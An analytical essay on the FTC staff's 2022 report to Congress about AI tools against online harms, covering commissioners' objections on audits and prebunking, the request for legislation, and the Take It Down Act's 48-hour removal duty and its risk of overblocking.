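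Phillips voted for the OpenX settlement but wrote separately. Millar and Marshall's *Major COPPA Settlements Close Out 2021* describes his concern that the case might imply companies are better off not reviewing apps at all. He asked the FTC to weigh its instinct to penalize against the benefits of encouraging companies to take care. His objection six months later was consistent with this earlier view, whether or not he mentioned OpenX again.

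The incentive he described can arise wherever a company's liability depends on what it knows. Federal law, for example, requires platforms to report the child sexual abuse material they know about but doesn't require them to search for it. Many large platforms search anyway, which suggests that other pressures, such as reputation, often outweigh the incentive to stay ignorant.

OpenX is also an extreme case. Its reviewers missed apps whose descriptions said they were for small children, and a company that misjudged a few ambiguous apps would have been a much less attractive target for the FTC. Full automation wouldn't have protected OpenX from every charge either, because the FTC also accused it of collecting location data from people who had opted out. The settlement required OpenX to re-review the apps in its exchange periodically, so the FTC was not telling companies to stop reviewing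 apps. COPPA is a children's privacy law and doesn't cover most of the harms in Congress's request, so a platform doesn't violate it just because a reviewer overlooks a fake review or an abusive post.

The staff's advice on impact assessments supports the objection better than OpenX does. According to Holland & Knight, the staff noted that the FTC and other regulators could obtain information from these assessments for investigations into deceptive and unfair practices. Suppose a platform tests its detection tool and records that it wrongly flags speakers of one dialect far more often than other speakers. The FTC could use that record against the platform, while a competitor that never ran the test would have no such record. Holland & Knight similarly warned its clients that the FTC might hold platforms responsible for the effects of AI tools even when the tools are meant to fight harmful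 content.

But regulators need such records to find out whether a tool is hurting people, and a company that discovers a serious fault and ignores it shouldn't be protected just because it looked. Congress could reduce the penalties for companies that promptly report and fix the faults they find. It could also hold companies responsible for what they should have known, which would remove most of the reward for not looking, though small companies might struggle to meet that standard. Neither kind of proposal appears in the accounts of the two statements. The objection is a good reason to add some protection to the advice on audits and human review, but not to abandon it.

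### Warning people about false claims in advance

Prebunking means showing people accurate information or a warning before they encounter an expected false claim. Before an election, for example, a platform that expects posts giving the wrong polling day might remind users of the correct one. The staff recognized prebunking as effective, according to Holland & Knight, and both Phillips and Wilson objected. They said it might create free-speech issues when the claims may be false but are not verifiably so.

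The polling-day example is easy because anyone can look up the date. Suppose instead that a platform expects people to claim that a new voting machine is unreliable. When it writes its warning, tests of the machine may be incomplete, and the platform hasn't seen the evidence people will offer, whereas an ordinary fact-checker can at least read the post first. If the machine turns out to be faulty, the platform will have taught its users to dismiss an accurate report.

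The staff recognized part of the difficulty, writing that the value of such work depends on whether people trust whoever decides what information is trustworthy. This is a substantial condition, since many of the people a warning is meant to reach may distrust both the platform and the officials it relies on. But people can also trust a source that is wrong, so the condition doesn't settle what a platform should do about a claim that is doubtful but not known to be false.

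The severity of the free-speech problem depends on who issues the warning. The First Amendment restricts the government, and a private platform that posts its own warning is exercising its right to speak. Prebunking also leaves other people's posts up. A constitutional problem would be much more likely if Congress required the warnings or an agency pressed platforms to issue them. A favorable discussion in a report to Congress falls well short of either, although the FTC regulates many of the companies that would read it.

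A broader concern about free speech doesn't depend on the Constitution. Holyoak, a later Republican commissioner, argued in her 2024 statement on the FTC's social media study that these companies' decisions about what is harmful or erroneous significantly affect public debate. On that view, a platform that wrongly warns hundreds of millions of people about a claim can distort the debate over it even if the government played no part. The same reasoning applies to labels and to decisions about which posts to recommend, as well as to prebunking.

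The staff could have met much of the objection by limiting their support for prebunking to claims that people can check. Some prebunking also teaches people to recognize common tricks, such as fake experts or doctored screenshots, without judging particular claims. A voter who has learned to check whether a quoted engineer exists can do so for claims from either side about voting machines.

### Why Wilson voted yes

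Wilson shared these objections, and Holland & Knight also attributes to her the complaints about the thin consultation and missing cost-benefit analysis. She still voted to send the report. According to JD Supra, she raised concerns at the open meeting about the discussion of misinformation, among other things, but emphasized her strong support for the conclusion that lawmakers should neither force nor push companies to use AI to look for harmful content.

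This makes Wilson's vote fairly easy to understand. The commissioners were deciding whether to send the whole report, and a concurring statement let her support its main advice to lawmakers while recording her objections to the rest. If she believed a mandate was the worst thing Congress might do, a flawed report arguing against one could still be worth sending.

Phillips also agreed that caution was needed, but he thought the FTC had not done the study, and for him a sensible conclusion didn't make up for that. The three Democrats' votes were enough to send the report, so neither Republican could have changed the outcome, and each was free to vote on the point that mattered most to them.

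### The request for legislation

Congress had asked the FTC to recommend laws that would advance the use of AI. The staff advised against mandates and put transparency and accountability first. According to the FTC, they did so partly because the large platforms were already using the tools.

One can read this as a failure to answer. A mandate is only one way for a law to promote a technology. Congress could also pay for research, fund shared collections of test data, or give legal protection to researchers who have to handle illegal images to test a tool. None of these would force a platform to use software that doesn't work. Large platforms already have the tools, but that is a weak reason not to promote them, since a small forum may lack the money and engineers to build its own. If the existing tools are as crude as the staff believed, that is a reason to help someone build better ones.

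The report's answer can also be defended as a justified no, which the wording of the request allowed. A law that spreads an unreliable tool also spreads its errors, and the staff thought that outsiders couldn't properly measure those errors without better access to data. Requiring disclosure before promoting the tools then makes sense, because the disclosures would show which tools deserve promotion. Accountability rules might even increase AI use in the long run, if platforms and their users become more willing to rely on tools that outsiders have tested.

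The defense works well for mandates, where the staff gave Congress a clear answer and good reasons. It works less well for research money and shared test data, which carry little risk of forcing bad tools on anyone and could produce some of the evidence the staff said was missing. A fuller answer would have considered these options separately, even if it rejected them.

It isn't clear which reading Phillips favored. Broadband Breakfast quoted his complaint that the report took too little care over Congress's questions, which could cover the request for legislation. But he tied the complaint mainly to the failure to learn from those who use the tools. The published accounts don't mention any law he wanted the staff to recommend or any objection to the advice against mandates. He generally agreed with the call for caution, so he may well have accepted that advice.

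### What Congress did next

Congress later passed a law on one of the harms it had listed, revenge pornography. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, and platforms had a year to comply, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. Platforms must also let people request the removal of such images, and must remove them and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user content, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

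In 2022 the FTC's staff warned Congress about laws that demand very quick takedowns. A short deadline can have much the same effect as a mandate to use software, because a platform without time for people to check each case will turn to software anyway. The FTC now enforces a law with such a deadline.

The Take It Down Act avoids some of the staff's concerns. A platform doesn't have to search everything its users upload for intimate images, because its duty begins with a request from someone who can say that the picture was shared without consent, which is context a classifier lacks. Platforms can find identical copies by fingerprint matching, as they do with known images of child abuse. The Act's reference to "known" copies raises a little of the OpenX problem again, since a platform that doesn't look for copies will know of fewer, but the Act also requires reasonable efforts to find them.

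The deadline is riskier when a platform can't tell whether a request is valid. Someone might falsely claim to be the person in a picture, or ask a platform to remove a lawful picture that embarrasses them. The platform has two days to decide, and the Act sets no comparable penalty for removing a lawful picture.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrongful removal costs the platform $50 in complaints and lost goodwill, and that the FTC penalizes one in every 100 refusals of a valid request. Refusing a valid request then costs about $531 on average. A platform that cared only about these costs would remove any picture when it thought the request had more than about a 9 percent chance of being valid, so it would grant many requests it believed were probably false. This gives victims some protection against a platform that is slow to act, but it also gives people with bad motives a way to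 get lawful images removed.

The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026, after its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 major companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of it. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. According to the FTC, the letters said that these companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still asking people to report platforms that had missed the deadline.

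The FTC's complaint site accepts reports about platforms that ignore valid requests to remove images or have no way to receive them. People whose lawful pictures a platform wrongly takes down don't fit either category, so the complaints will give the FTC little information about the overblocking that its staff warned of in 2022.
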